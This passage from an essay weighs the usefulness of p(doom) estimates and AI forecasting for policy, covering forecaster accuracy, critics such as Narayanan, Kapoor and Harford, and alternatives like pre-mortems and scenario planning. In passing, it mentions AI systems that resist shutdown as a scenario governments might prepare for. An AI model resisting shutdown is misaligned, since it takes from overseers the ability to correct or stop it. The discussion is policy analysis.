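Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some people expected scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2025. The best score was about 80%, though OpenAI later found that many of the problems models failed had faulty tests.

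### What AI forecasters might add

Almost everything researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a few years. A study of 25-year forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten calls the "lone bright spot", tested only human forecasters.

AI systems have a practical advantage here. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and it gave its reasons. A system this fast could answer a thousand questions about rare events, which no panel of volunteers would do carefully. Researchers could also test an AI's long-range forecasts without waiting, by training it without any knowledge of recent decades and then asking it about them, but it is difficult to keep later information out. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims that models have matched superforecasters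 on past questions, because many of the studies behind them report that information leaked.

Governments mostly want to know what a policy would change. Forecasts of that are harder to test, because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the results with the AI's forecasts.

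The main obstacle remains that a good forecaster of other subjects may be a bad forecaster of AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the cases in which they underestimated AI. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which may fail when a technology is changing this fast. When researchers told an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, it raised its estimates for every question about AI without working out the consequences.

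### Can governments decide without a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is illegitimate to base policy on unreliable estimates, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would certainly burden many people because of a speculative danger. They would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

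The essay appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, and one reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that uncertainty also weakens the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, he argued, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it. He also thought that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high, not only if it is negligible.

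A government also can't avoid the question by doing nothing. Suppose a licensing law would cost 0.1% as much as a catastrophe and would remove a fifth of the risk. It is worth its cost if

risk × 1/5 > 0.1%

that is, if the risk is above 0.5%. A government that rejects the law because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone says so.

This reply shows that decisions need some judgement of probability, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement is accurate. Some decisions also need little precision. In this example the government only has to decide whether the risk is above 0.5%, so it can ignore the difference between 2% and 20%. One of Hanania's readers thinks that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, and a sceptic from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration wrote that his group considered even 0.1–1% "frighteningly high".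 More expensive measures have higher thresholds, and for those the difference between 2% and 20% can matter a great deal.

Some choices don't depend on the size of the risk. A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* pointed out that a measure that halves the risk does so whether the risk was 27% or 2%. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore choose between two safety measures without a p(doom), but needs one to decide how large the budget should be.

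### The term as a badge

Some people who worry about AI, or who are happy to use probabilities, still want to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that the term is both ambiguous and unpersuasive. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, he says, and tend to reject both the number and the claim when the claim also sounds strange. He notes that campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war without making everything depend on a percentage. He would rather people got used to probabilities by saying that there is a 60% chance they will come to a party.

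He also thinks the term has become a way to signal group membership. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and some give a high number to show that they belong. Opponents can then dismiss all of them as "doomers" when one makes a bad argument. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about signalling. If they are right, a stated figure may partly reflect what the speaker's friends want to hear, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

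One of King's readers replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks someone out far more than using the term "p(doom)" does. Another objection was that people who are told AI is "risky" can answer that all technologies are, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. *In partial defence of p(doom)* adds that outsiders can quickly learn from a number how worried someone is, which gives them a reason to ask why.

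Harford worries that people never get to the "why". Forecasts can serve as small talk or as bids for attention, and he wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. He tells the story of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company wouldn't have known what to build. A p(doom) of 10% has the same defect, because a government can't use it to decide whether to prepare for engineered diseases or for systems that resist shutdown.

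Shendruk is blunter and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that Hubinger's 10% isn't a statistic, and Hinton says much the same of his own figure. But she goes too far when she says that combining many such guesses only produces "a single baseless number". In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the questions that have resolved. Combining forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors that everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress.

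Shendruk also thinks the numbers distract people from harm that AI already does, such as fraud with faked videos. The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, has more than 1,600 entries. These harms are a reason for journalists to write about something other than the estimates, but they don't affect whether 10% is too high. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she has written that they vary so widely "because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the more worried forecasters, which she would have no reason to think if she were entirely clueless.

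### Alternatives to a single number

A forecaster can add what the number leaves out, as Bates did by showing his whole distribution of results. A very wide range, such as 10–90%, helps less because it leaves most decisions open. Forecasters would probably help more by giving a best guess and stating how strong the evidence is, how much informed people disagree, and what would change their own minds.

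Precise questions remove much of the ambiguity, but they can leave out what matters. A Metaculus forecast put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. To make this checkable, Metaculus defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because a system can pass an exam without being able to do a person's job. They would rather see forecasts of AI's effects on employment or military spending.

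Forecasts of smaller disasters, which Harford favours and the Automated AI Risk Outlook includes, can be checked and are closer to the subject. They would be most useful if small disasters predicted large ones, as they do with asteroid impacts. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that this holds for AI. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Such a trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction from today's systems, but most people who give a high p(doom) are worried about future ones.

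People can also argue about AI risk without giving a probability. Yudkowsky, despite his own very high figure, dislikes p(doom) and suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, according to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. Their answers would show how they think the danger works. Someone who says "better security at AI companies" and someone who says "a worldwide ban" disagree about what would prevent extinction, as well as how likely it is.

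Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center took another approach, a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that a disaster had happened and worked backwards to its causes. They chose a terrorist attack that uses AI and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that the attackers would probably use either a model that anyone can download or a company's model with poor safeguards. A government could use that to decide where to look first, even if it has no idea how likely such an attack is.

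Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several possible AGI futures and decide in advance what would make them change course. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. One suggested trigger for changing course is AI automating more than half of AI research. But planners can't prepare for everything, so they still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. Governments don't plan for an alien landing, despite its enormous consequences, because they think it is very unlikely.
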